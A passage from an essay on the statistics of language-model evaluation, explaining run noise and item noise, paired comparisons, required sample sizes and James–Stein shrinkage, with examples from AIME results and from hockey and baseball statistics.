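Sixteen runs cut the run noise to a quarter, but the standard error for new questions falls by only about an eighth. The 1.1 points tell a tester how far the average would typically move if the same model took the same 30 items another 16 times. The 7.7 points tell the tester how far the average typically lies from the model's true score on problems of this kind. In NIST's terms, the smaller figure is for benchmark accuracy and the larger one is for generalized accuracy. An error bar based only on the spread between runs leaves out item noise completely. (With so few items, even the usual interval of two standard errors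 either side is unreliable, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue.)

Item noise is irrelevant when the goal is to know a fixed set of questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published question list. Most benchmarks aren't like that. In another of Wang's examples, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both would give the same answers every time. There is no run noise, but the number of correct answers still has a standard deviation of about 5 over different draws of questions, so the two-question lead means little.

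The benefit of repeated runs depends on the mix of items. Miller considers a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most items could go either way. Two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. On 30 items, the standard error would fall from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best.

Answers to new items always help more than the same number of repeat answers to old ones, but testers repeat runs because good new problems are scarce. In the first example, 16 runs on 30 items produce 480 answers and a standard error of 7.7 points, while a single run on 480 different items would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

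### Evidence from 30-question mathematics tests

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, changing only the random seed (the number that starts off a computer's random choices). Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points. The text describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but if answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, which it reaches when a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The 15 points are presumably the difference between a model's best and worst runs.

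A larger comparison in the same paper fits the formula better. Over ten seeds, models that averaged above 20% on the 2024 AIME had standard deviations between 3.1 and 8.9 points. R1-Distill, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Open-RS1, a further-trained version whose developers had reported strong gains, averaged 28.9%, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If a tester ran each model once, their scores would differ by two or more questions about half the time.

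Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested R1-Distill models of four sizes and published the scores of all 64 runs for each. This is enough to estimate both kinds of noise. The standard deviation between runs is the run noise, and subtracting its square from $p(1-p)/30$ leaves the square of the item noise:

| Parameters | Average, 2024 AIME | Lowest and highest run | Run noise, one run | Item noise | Average, 2025 AIME |
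| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 20.0%, 43.3% | 5.9 points | 6.0 points | 23.7% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 36.7%, 70.0% | 6.6 points | 6.2 points | 40.0% |
| 14 billion | 69.2% | 56.7%, 80.0% | 5.2 points | 6.6 points | 52.0% |
| 32 billion | 71.8% | 60.0%, 83.3% | 5.3 points | 6.2 points | 56.6% |

Run noise and item noise are about equally large for a single run. Averaging 64 runs reduces the run noise to less than one point but leaves about 6 points of item noise.

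The 2025 averages show how much the choice of problems can affect a score. All four models scored between 7 and 17 points lower than on the 2024 problems, even though each average again comes from 64 runs. If the two contests were random draws from the same pool, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 9 points, so even the largest drop is only modestly surprising. The 2024 problems may also have leaked into the models' training data. But leaks probably don't fully explain the drop, because *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, and most did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems than on those from other years.

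Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft also ran models 50 times each on the 2025 AIME, and report that the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill ranged from 30% to 70% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. These ranges are probably a little too wide. R1-Distill's standard deviation was 5.8 points, so 50 runs should typically span about 26 points rather than 40. The report presents the results as smoothed curves, which extend past the most extreme runs.

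Abdin and colleagues warn that even five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. With R1-Distill's standard deviation, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 3.7 points. About one pair in six should therefore differ by at least 5 points, and fewer than one in a hundred by at least 10. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

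Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same items. A hard problem tends to be hard for both, so much of the item noise cancels. Wang found that in such comparisons, run noise was about twice as large as item noise on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Run noise was about six times as large as item noise for two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks.

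### Why a fixed seed doesn't remove the noise

A tester who fixes the random seed can get nearly the same score every time, but this hides how much the score varies between seeds. Zhu and colleagues chose 16 seeds at random and ran each model 16 times with each one. For the two smaller models, the average stopped changing after at most two runs, because later runs repeated earlier answers. But the averages differed widely between seeds, ranging from 41.7% to 65.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME.

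Those 16 averages have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, almost as large as the 6.6 points for single runs with fresh seeds. If the repeats had been independent, their standard deviation would have been about 1.6 points. With two of the 16 seeds, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion-parameter model, although the larger model was nearly 15 points better over 64 fresh runs. Using the same seed for both models didn't make the comparison fair because, as Wang points out, a fixed seed gives repeatable results only for exactly the same model.

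Lowering the temperature reduces run noise but can make success rates vary more between questions. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run noise but triples $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 such questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points however many runs the tester makes, while repeated runs at the original temperature could have brought it down towards 5.3. Lowering the temperature can also change how good the answers are, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it made scores steadier but often lower.

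Other choices shift the score in every run, so averaging runs can't remove their effect. When Zhu and colleagues reordered the answer options on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the R1-Distill models' scores changed by 7 to 12 points. Repeating the test without any changes moved the averages by less than one point. Scores also changed by up to 3.9 points between published versions of the same AIME problems that treat diagrams differently. Marking rules and scaffolds can have similar effects.

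Hardware effects can be hard to tell from ordinary run noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and got 2024 AIME averages up to 8 points apart for one model and 6 for another. With ten runs per average, chance alone would typically spread five averages over 4 or 5 points. The 8-point spread suggests hardware made a difference, but the 6-point spread could easily be chance.

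### Larger tests and the models of 2026

Scores vary much less from run to run on longer tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the AIME and 0.3 on MATH500, though the MATH500 figure comes from only three runs. Abdin and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 points on Omni-MATH, which has over 4,000 problems, for every model they ran repeatedly except o3-mini, whose standard deviation was 5.1. A partly failed run might explain o3-mini's figure, but sampling alone can't, because the percentage of heads in 4,000 independent coin tosses would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

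The best evidence on newer models comes from *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), which tested 22 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus. The test has 820 problems, many with partial credit, and nearly all the models took it five times. It reports ability in logits (units of log-odds), and the leaderboard spans about 3 logits. A single run typically differed from the model's average by 0.05 logits. The difference was below 0.16 in 95% of cases and never exceeded about 0.30. One run was enough to establish the broad order, but Patel and colleagues recommend several runs to separate models ranked next to each other.

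This steadiness seems to come from the length of the test. Run noise was roughly the same for strong and weak models. If GIM had only 30 problems of the same kind, the typical difference would be about 0.26 logits, and one run in twenty would be off by 0.84 or more. By comparison, GPT 5.4 gained 0.62 logits when Patel and colleagues raised its thinking budget from low to high. The 2026 models would still vary a lot on a short test of suitable difficulty. They can look steadier on an easy one, because scores have little room to vary when a model's true score is near 100%. With a true score of 95% on 30 items, run noise can't exceed 4.0 points.

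GIM also gives a rough idea of item noise. Patel and colleagues scored each model separately on the 615 problems they were about to publish and the 205 they kept private. None of the problems had been published yet, so no model could have trained on them. The two scores typically differed by 0.13 logits, and in one case in twenty by more than 0.45. Run noise alone would typically produce a difference of only about 0.06, so most of the gap must come from the problems.

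### Related items

The variance formula assumes that the items are independent draws. But many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a single misreading of the passage may make all the answers wrong. In the extreme case where a model always gets all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, ten passages with three questions each provide only as much information as ten independent questions.

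Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Subtract the overall average from the score on each question, and let $D_c$ be the total of these differences in group $c$. Then, to a very close approximation,

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

When a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the differences add up and $D_c$ is large. When the questions are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If every group has $m$ questions and the correlation between questions in a group is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. With three questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so 30 questions give only as much information as 15 independent ones. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error then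 rises from 8.4 points to 11.8.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three real benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them shows how many independent questions each benchmark is worth:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
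| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third as much information. More questions on the same passages would add very little.

Repeated answers to one item are also related. A tester who treats 16 runs on 30 items as 480 independent answers would get a standard error of 2.2 points in the first example, instead of the correct 7.7. Repeated sampling can therefore have as large an effect as Miller's threefold increase, which came from the DROP passages. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, wrongly attributes that increase to repeated sampling.

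GIM's published intervals may be too narrow. Five other models grade each answer, and the calculation of the standard error treats their grades as separate observations, even though they agree closely. Most of the 95% intervals extend only about 0.05 logits on either side of the score. If they accounted for all the noise, the public and private scores would typically differ by about 0.04 logits, a third of the actual difference.

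The right approach is less obvious when items are related only by subject. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge that covers many academic and professional subjects. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, argue that its questions aren't independent, since a model that does well in mathematics will probably do well in physics too. These correlations make the score less certain as a measure of general knowledge, because a different choice of subjects could have produced a different result. But they don't make it less certain as an estimate of the full MMLU score when a tester saves money by using a random subset of the questions. The error in that estimate is the difference between the two scores, so whatever the subset shares with the full test cancels.

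## When a short test can still rank models

The reliability formula from hockey, $r = n/(n+M)$, also shows how well a benchmark can rank a given group of models if $n$ is the number of test items instead of shots.

### Broad fields and close leaders

If a group of models averages 70% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance variance of a single answer averages 0.1875 and the variance of the true scores is 0.0225. $M$ is the ratio of the two, about 8 items, so a 30-item test has a reliability of 0.78. If $M$ is 205 shots for forwards, their shooting percentage reaches that reliability only after about 740 shots each, nearly two seasons at Ovechkin's 2013–14 rate.

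For the closely matched field from earlier, with a standard deviation of 2 points and an $M$ of about 525, the same 30 items have a reliability of only 0.05:

| Spread of true scores (standard deviation) | $M$ | Reliability, 30 items | Reliability, 500 items | Chance that 30 items order a random pair correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points | 8 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 85% |
| 10 points | 20 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 78% |
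| 5 points | 83 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 2 points | 525 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 57% |

The last column assumes that true scores and errors both follow the normal curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a 30-item test is barely better than guessing for the closest group.

A leaderboard can have high overall reliability because it separates strong models from weak ones, even though the order of its top five is often mostly luck. Scores near 100% vary less by chance, which helps slightly in ranking the leaders. For a group that averages 90% with a spread of 2 points, $M$ falls to about 225, but a 30-item test still has a reliability of only 0.12.

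Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide evidence that short tests can rank a broad field. They studied tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Four of the nine benchmarks on one leaderboard they analysed had 50 tasks or fewer. When they treated each combination of model and scaffold as one competitor, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For a 50-task test, even the lower figure implies an $M$ of only 3.5 tasks. (They calculated reliability in log-odds and counted only noise that can change the order, so this $M$ isn't directly comparable with those in the table.)

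### Comparing models on the same items

The formula understates how well a short test can rank models because it treats the luck in each model's score as independent. That is true of two hockey players. McDavid and Pastrnak never take the same shot against the same goalie, so if one of them had easier chances, nothing in the other's record cancels this out. But two models usually answer the same questions, so much of the item noise cancels. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models item by item.

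Give an item +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. Let $b$ be the share of items that only the first model solves, and $c$ the share that only the second solves. The average of these values is $b-c$, the gap in accuracy. The average of their squares is $b+c$, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of items gives the variance of the observed gap:

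$$\text{standard error of the gap}^2 = \frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}$$

Items that both models solve or both miss add nothing to $b$ or $c$. If two models nearly always succeed and fail on the same items, the gap between their scores can therefore be estimated very precisely, even if each score is uncertain.

Suppose one model scores 78% on 500 items and another scores 75%. Both solve 350 items, neither solves 85, only the first solves 40, and only the second solves 25, so $b$ is 0.08 and $c$ is 0.05. With pairing, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 1.6 points. Someone who saw only the two scores would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. Getting that down to 1.6 without pairing would take nearly 1,400 items. But even with pairing, the gap is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

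Most people reading a leaderboard can't see which items each model solved. Wang offers them a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. The paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.4 times as large.

Suppose two models have the same chance of solving each item, though some items are harder than others. When we compare their scores, the item noise cancels and only the run noise of the two models is left. Run noise is typically about half of the variance in a single run, as it was for the R1-Distill models on the AIME, so the difference between the two scores has about the same variance as one score. This rule works best for models of similar overall ability, and Wang left out pairs whose scores were very far apart.

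For ranking, the rule cuts $M$ in half. In the group with a spread of 2 points, $M$ falls from 525 items to about 260. The reliability of a 500-item test rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The reliability of a 30-item test rises only from 0.05 to 0.10, and its chance of ordering a random pair correctly rises from 57% to 60%.

Pairing helps more when testers also average several runs, since most of the noise left after pairing is noise between runs. Wang gives the example of two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If their single-run scores are treated as independent, they must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench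 Verified. The paired gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive stages of training.

### The exact test on 30 items

On a short test, two models may disagree on so few items that the standard error is unreliable. McNemar's exact test avoids this problem by using only the items on which they disagree and counting how many favour each model. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items did. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the test to compare that model with a version of Llama.

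Suppose that on a 30-item test, one model solves three problems that the other misses and misses one that the other solves, so it leads by two problems, or 6.7 points. If the models are equally good, each of these four disagreements is like a coin toss, and the four together have 16 equally likely outcomes. Five of those favor the first model by at least three to one and five favor the second by as much, so the p-value is 10/16, or 0.63. The standard error formula would give about 0.31, half the correct figure.

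To reach the 5% level, the first model must win at least six problems if it loses none, because a split of five to nothing has a p-value of 0.063. If it loses one, it must win eight, and if it loses two, it must win ten. On a 30-item test with one run per model, a lead must therefore be at least 20 points to be significant, which is larger than nearly any gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

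As with ordinary standard errors, related items can make the p-values too small. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) tested models on 100 programming tasks, each at five levels of information about the source code, with and without an extra listing of the program. Each model therefore has 500 pairs of runs, but the five pairs from one task are not independent, so the paper also reports on how many of the 100 tasks the listing helped or hurt. *MameLoshnLM* has a similar problem when it compares models word by word, since words from the same sentence are related.

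### How many items a gap requires

A significant result from a completed test is one thing. A tester who is planning a benchmark also wants to know how likely it is to detect a gap of a given size, which statisticians call its power. At the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If $V$ is the variance of the gap from a single item and $\delta$ is the true gap, the number of items is

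$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times V}{\delta^2}$$

Without pairing, $V$ is the sum of the two models' chance variances, or about 0.32 when both score around 80%. With pairing, it is $b+c-\delta^2$. If the models disagree on 10% of items, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 1,950 items, compared with 6,300 for each model without pairing. Wang's rule implies that two models at 80% typically disagree on about 16% of items, so the middle column below is probably the most realistic for single runs:

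| True gap | Unpaired | Paired, models disagree on 16% of items | Paired, models disagree on 10% of items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 490 | 310 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,100 | 1,950 |
| 1 point | 25,100 | 12,600 | 7,800 |

A benchmark with 500 items can detect a gap of about 5 points between two models that score around 80%, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, can detect a gap of about 8 points. The formula is inaccurate for 30 items, but the exact test gives a lower limit on the detectable gap. Even if the weaker model never solved a problem that the stronger one missed, the true gap would have to be about 25 points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

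These numbers apply to a single pair of models chosen in advance. A leaderboard of six models has 15 pairs, and one of twenty has 190. If all twenty were equally good, tests at the 5% level could find around nine "significant" differences. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With 190 pairs on a 30-item test, one model would have to solve 13 problems that the other missed, and miss none that the other solved.

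A sound ranking needs both pairing, which makes differences between models easier to detect, and a correction for the number of comparisons, which makes them harder to detect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, reached that conclusion after comparing six models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The result is often a ranking with clear tiers but no clear order within them. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), for example, most pairs of models still differed significantly on multiple-choice questions after a correction for the number of pairs, but models with nearly equal scores did not.

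### Evidence from shortened benchmarks

Researchers can check the arithmetic by drawing a small sample of items from a long benchmark and seeing whether the sample ranks models in the same order as the whole. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this with hundreds of models on four benchmarks. They looked for the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a sample ranks the pair correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, where the models scored between 10% and 59%, this gap was 6.6 points for 50 random items and 4.4 points for 100.

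Wang's rule predicts these results very well. A test ranks two models correctly 80% of the time when the true gap between them is 0.84 standard errors. For models that answer about a third of the questions correctly, that gap is 5.6 points with 50 items and 4.0 with 100. Yauney and colleagues didn't count ties as correct, which adds about half an item to the required gap and raises the predictions to 6.6 and 4.5 points.

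Their standard is much easier to meet than the one in the sample-size table. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while an 80% chance of a significant result requires 2.8. For the same gap, the stricter standard requires about 11 times as many items. A developer choosing between two training methods may accept being right four times out of five, especially if a wrong choice does little harm, but someone announcing that one model is better than another should probably want more certainty.

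Choosing the items carefully helps with very small samples. With 50 items, the best method Yauney and colleagues tested could rank two models whose scores were only 4.1 points apart. Its advantage had mostly disappeared by 250 items. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) also found that items chosen because they separate models well are the most sensitive to test settings.

The results also show that short tests rank models of different sizes more reliably than models of similar size. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other. With 25 items, no method could reliably order pairs that close. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of at least 2 points to order a pair reliably, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that. In a separate comparison, about a third of pairs of models with 6 to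 8 billion parameters were too close for 100 items to order reliably, as were about a third of pairs with 68 to 72 billion. When one model came from each group, only 7% of pairs were too close.

In that study, models in the middle were the hardest to rank. The top-ranked 8-billion-parameter model was far enough ahead of two-thirds of the others for 25 items to be useful, while a model in the middle was far enough from only a third. Ranking is difficult wherever models are crowded together, including at the top of many leaderboards, because many developers release similar models at about the same time.

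A short test can rank a broad field of models well and still be a poor guide to their absolute scores. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) contains 551 shortened tasks from 35 benchmarks for retrieval models, which find the documents most relevant to a query. Most of the tasks have 50 to 200 queries. On the 18 tasks shared with one of the full benchmarks, the short version ranked 24 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.975 and no model moving more than four places. The average score was about 7 points lower than on the full version. On another benchmark, the short version's average was about 7 points higher, again with almost no change in the ranking.

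The order of models with nearly equal scores was less reliable. Tateno redrew the tasks within each benchmark 2,000 times and recalculated the overall scores of 33 models. The leader, with 64.9 points, never fell to second place. The next three models had 63.80, 63.68 and 63.64 points, and pairs of them swapped places in 31% to 45% of the redraws. Tateno advises against treating a gap of less than one point as a difference in rank.

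The first and second models never swapped places in the redraws, even though their scores were only 1.1 points apart and their 95% intervals, about 2.1 points on either side of each score, mostly overlapped. If their errors had been independent, they would have swapped in nearly a quarter of the redraws. They didn't because an easy set of tasks raises both scores. The swap rates among the next three models imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for the gap between two models, compared with 1.5 if their errors were independent. Scoring both models on the same tasks therefore improved precision as much as using about twenty times as many tasks would have. Wang's rule predicts only a doubling, and the difference is probably because retrieval models have little or no run noise. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are tied.

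But the redraws all used the same 35 benchmarks. A model that specialises in Japanese ranked 28th out of 38 overall and first on the Japanese tasks, so a different choice of benchmarks could reorder models much more than the redraws did.

### When more items don't help

The sample-size table assumes that all items are equally useful, but benchmarks differ in how well their items separate models. *Signal and Noise* divided the spread in scores between models by the fluctuation in scores during training. This ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models predicted the order of larger ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted much on its own.

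A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted the ranking of larger models better than the whole of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions. A sample of 300 was less noisy than a set of about 30,000 questions written by a language model. For several benchmarks, using more than about 1,000 questions helped little. With 1,000 questions, the sampling noise in a score is already below 1.6 points, so other differences between benchmarks matter more.

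The paper also found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects predicted the order slightly better than the full test, by 2.6 percentage points. It suggests that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects. Ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be there by chance.

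A benchmark's ratio also depends on which models are tested, so a test that is useless for one generation of models can be informative for the next. On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, the ratio was 8.7 for models trained with a computing budget similar to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 1.9 at a 32-billion-parameter budget. At the larger budget, the best and worst models differed by less than 3% of their average score. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the ratio rose from 0.9 at the 1.5-billion budget to about 4.5 at the 7-billion budget, presumably because the problems were too hard to show any differences between the smallest models.

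Developers who can see a model's internal probabilities can also get more information from each item by recording how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of just marking its answer right or wrong. In *Signal and Noise*, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio for MBPP, a set of programming problems, from 2.0 to 41.8. Small models' scores then predicted the order of larger models for 95% of pairs, up from 68%. But a model can give the reference answer a high probability and still fail to write a working program, and outside testers often can't see these probabilities.

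More items also can't remove an error that affects every item. Many benchmarks for open-ended writing use another AI model as a judge, and if that judge favours one model's style, it will do so throughout the test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated that with one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of four such benchmarks would range from 0.60 to 0.79. The smallest detectable difference between two models, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 0.58 to 1.24 points with 30 items and would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points with unlimited items. On three of the four benchmarks, using two judges on 30 items was more reliable than using one judge on any number of items.

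Scaffolds limit the ranking of AI agents in the same way. The high reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues found were for complete systems, and a company choosing a system to use may need nothing more. But people often read these leaderboards as rankings of the underlying models. Some models work especially well with a particular scaffold, and for that purpose the advantage is noise. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking is

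$$r = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' true abilities, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to how well each model suits each scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and every model uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models on individual benchmarks. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have added at most 0.10.

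Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks was more effective. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, Hardy and colleagues projected a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they came from nine.

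## Moving noisy scores towards an average

In an earlier example, a forward shot 18% over 205 shots in a league where forwards averaged 10%, and the best estimate of the forward's true score was 14%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves an observed score towards a group average, and the less data behind the score, the further it moves. The adjustment needs only two numbers about the group, its average and its stabilisation point $M$. For hockey players, both come from league records, but for AI models it is less clear which models belong in the group.

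### Adding average shots to a player's record

Write $\mu$ for the group average, and suppose a player scores $k$ goals on $n$ shots. The shrunken estimate is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k + M\mu}{n + M}$$

In effect, the formula adds $M$ shots at the group's average rate to the player's record. For example, if a forward has 10 goals on 40 shots (25%) in a group with an average of 10% and an $M$ of 200, the formula adds 200 shots and 20 goals. The estimate is then 30 out of 240, or 12.5%. The reliability of 40 shots is 40/240, or one sixth, so the estimate lies one sixth of the way from the average to the raw percentage.

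The formula comes from the beta-binomial model. The binomial part is the assumption that every shot goes in with probability $p$, the player's true score. The beta part is a prior, an assumed distribution of true scores in the group, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. A player with true score $p$ gets $k$ goals on $n$ shots with a probability proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of $p$ given those goals is proportional to the product of the two, $p^{\alpha+k-1}(1-p)^{\beta+n-k-1}$. This is another beta distribution, with the goals added to $\alpha$ and the misses added to $\beta$.

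The mean of a beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so setting $\alpha = M\mu$ and $\beta = M(1-\mu)$ gives the estimate above. This $M$ equals the stabilisation point from before. The distribution has variance $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)/(M+1)$, so the average of $p(1-p)$ is $\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2 = M\sigma^2$.

The updated distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For the forward with 10 goals, it has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the true score is probably between 8% and 17%. The prior also had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the 40 shots didn't make the estimate more precise, although they moved it by 2.5 points.

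### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

The beta-binomial estimate depends on a prior. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a result that doesn't. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Bradley Efron, sets it out for $N$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Each score is a true value $\theta_i$ plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. If $S$ is the sum of the squared scores, the James–Stein estimate is

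$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{N-2}{S}\right) z_i$$

With three or more scores, these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. This version shrinks the scores towards zero. The version that shrinks them towards their own average uses $N-3$ instead of $N-2$ and measures scores and estimates relative to that average. Its guarantee requires at least four scores.

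If every score is multiplied by a constant $c$, the expected total squared error is $c^2N + (1-c)^2\sum\theta_i^2$, where the first term is noise and the second is the bias from shrinking. Lowering $c$ slightly below 1 reduces the total error, because the noise falls roughly in proportion to the change while the bias grows only with its square. The best $c$ is $1 - N/(N + \sum\theta_i^2)$. Nobody knows the true values, but the expected value of $S$ is $N + \sum\theta_i^2$, so the scores can be used to estimate how far to shrink.

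Estimating $c$ adds error, which is why the formula has $N-2$ instead of $N$. The expected total squared error is $N - (N-2)^2\,\mathrm{E}[1/S]$, where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over repeated samples. This is no improvement on the raw scores when there are two of them, but it is when there are three or more. For ten scores whose true values vary as much as the noise does, the raw scores have an expected total squared error of 10. Someone who knew the prior could reduce this to 5, and James–Stein reduces it to 6.

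The ten quantities don't have to be related, which many people find hard to believe. But if the true values are far apart compared with the noise, $S$ is large and the estimates barely move, so moving them reduces the error very little.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied the method to baseball. They took 18 batters with 45 at-bats each early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of it, about 370 more at-bats each. The 18 averaged .265, and the James–Stein formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from that. This corresponds to an $M$ of about 170 at-bats. Here are six of the players:

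| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of the season |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

The shrunken estimates were closer for 16 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was only 28% of that of the raw averages. Most of this gain came from the group average. Predicting .265 for everybody, without looking at any player's own record, would have given a total error only about 14% larger than James–Stein. (It helped that the 18 players happened to average .265 in both periods.)

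The theorem covers only the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. Rodriguez's raw batting average was only 4 points too low, but shrinkage made the estimate 30 points too high. Unusual cases are most at risk. The chapter describes a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine, but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. Similarly, Clemente was an extraordinarily good hitter, but the formula shrank his average as if he were a fairly ordinary one having a good month.

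One remedy is to limit how far any score can move. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate would be .334 instead of .294, and the group would lose only about 10% of the benefit.

Shrinkage also works for hockey goalies. *Predicting Save Percentage for NHL Goalies with James-Stein Estimation*, a student paper, used the first month of the 2016–17 season to predict the full-season save percentages of 20 goalies. The shrunken estimates were closer than the raw first-month percentages for 15 of them. The paper reports that the raw percentages had 2.16 times the mean squared error of the shrunken estimates, but the figures in its table are absolute errors. Squaring them raises the ratio to about 5.

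Even so, James–Stein seems to have shrunk the scores too little. Predicting the group average of 91.9% for all 20 goalies would have been slightly more accurate. With so few goalies, the estimate of how much they truly differ is very noisy.

### A prior for NHL forwards

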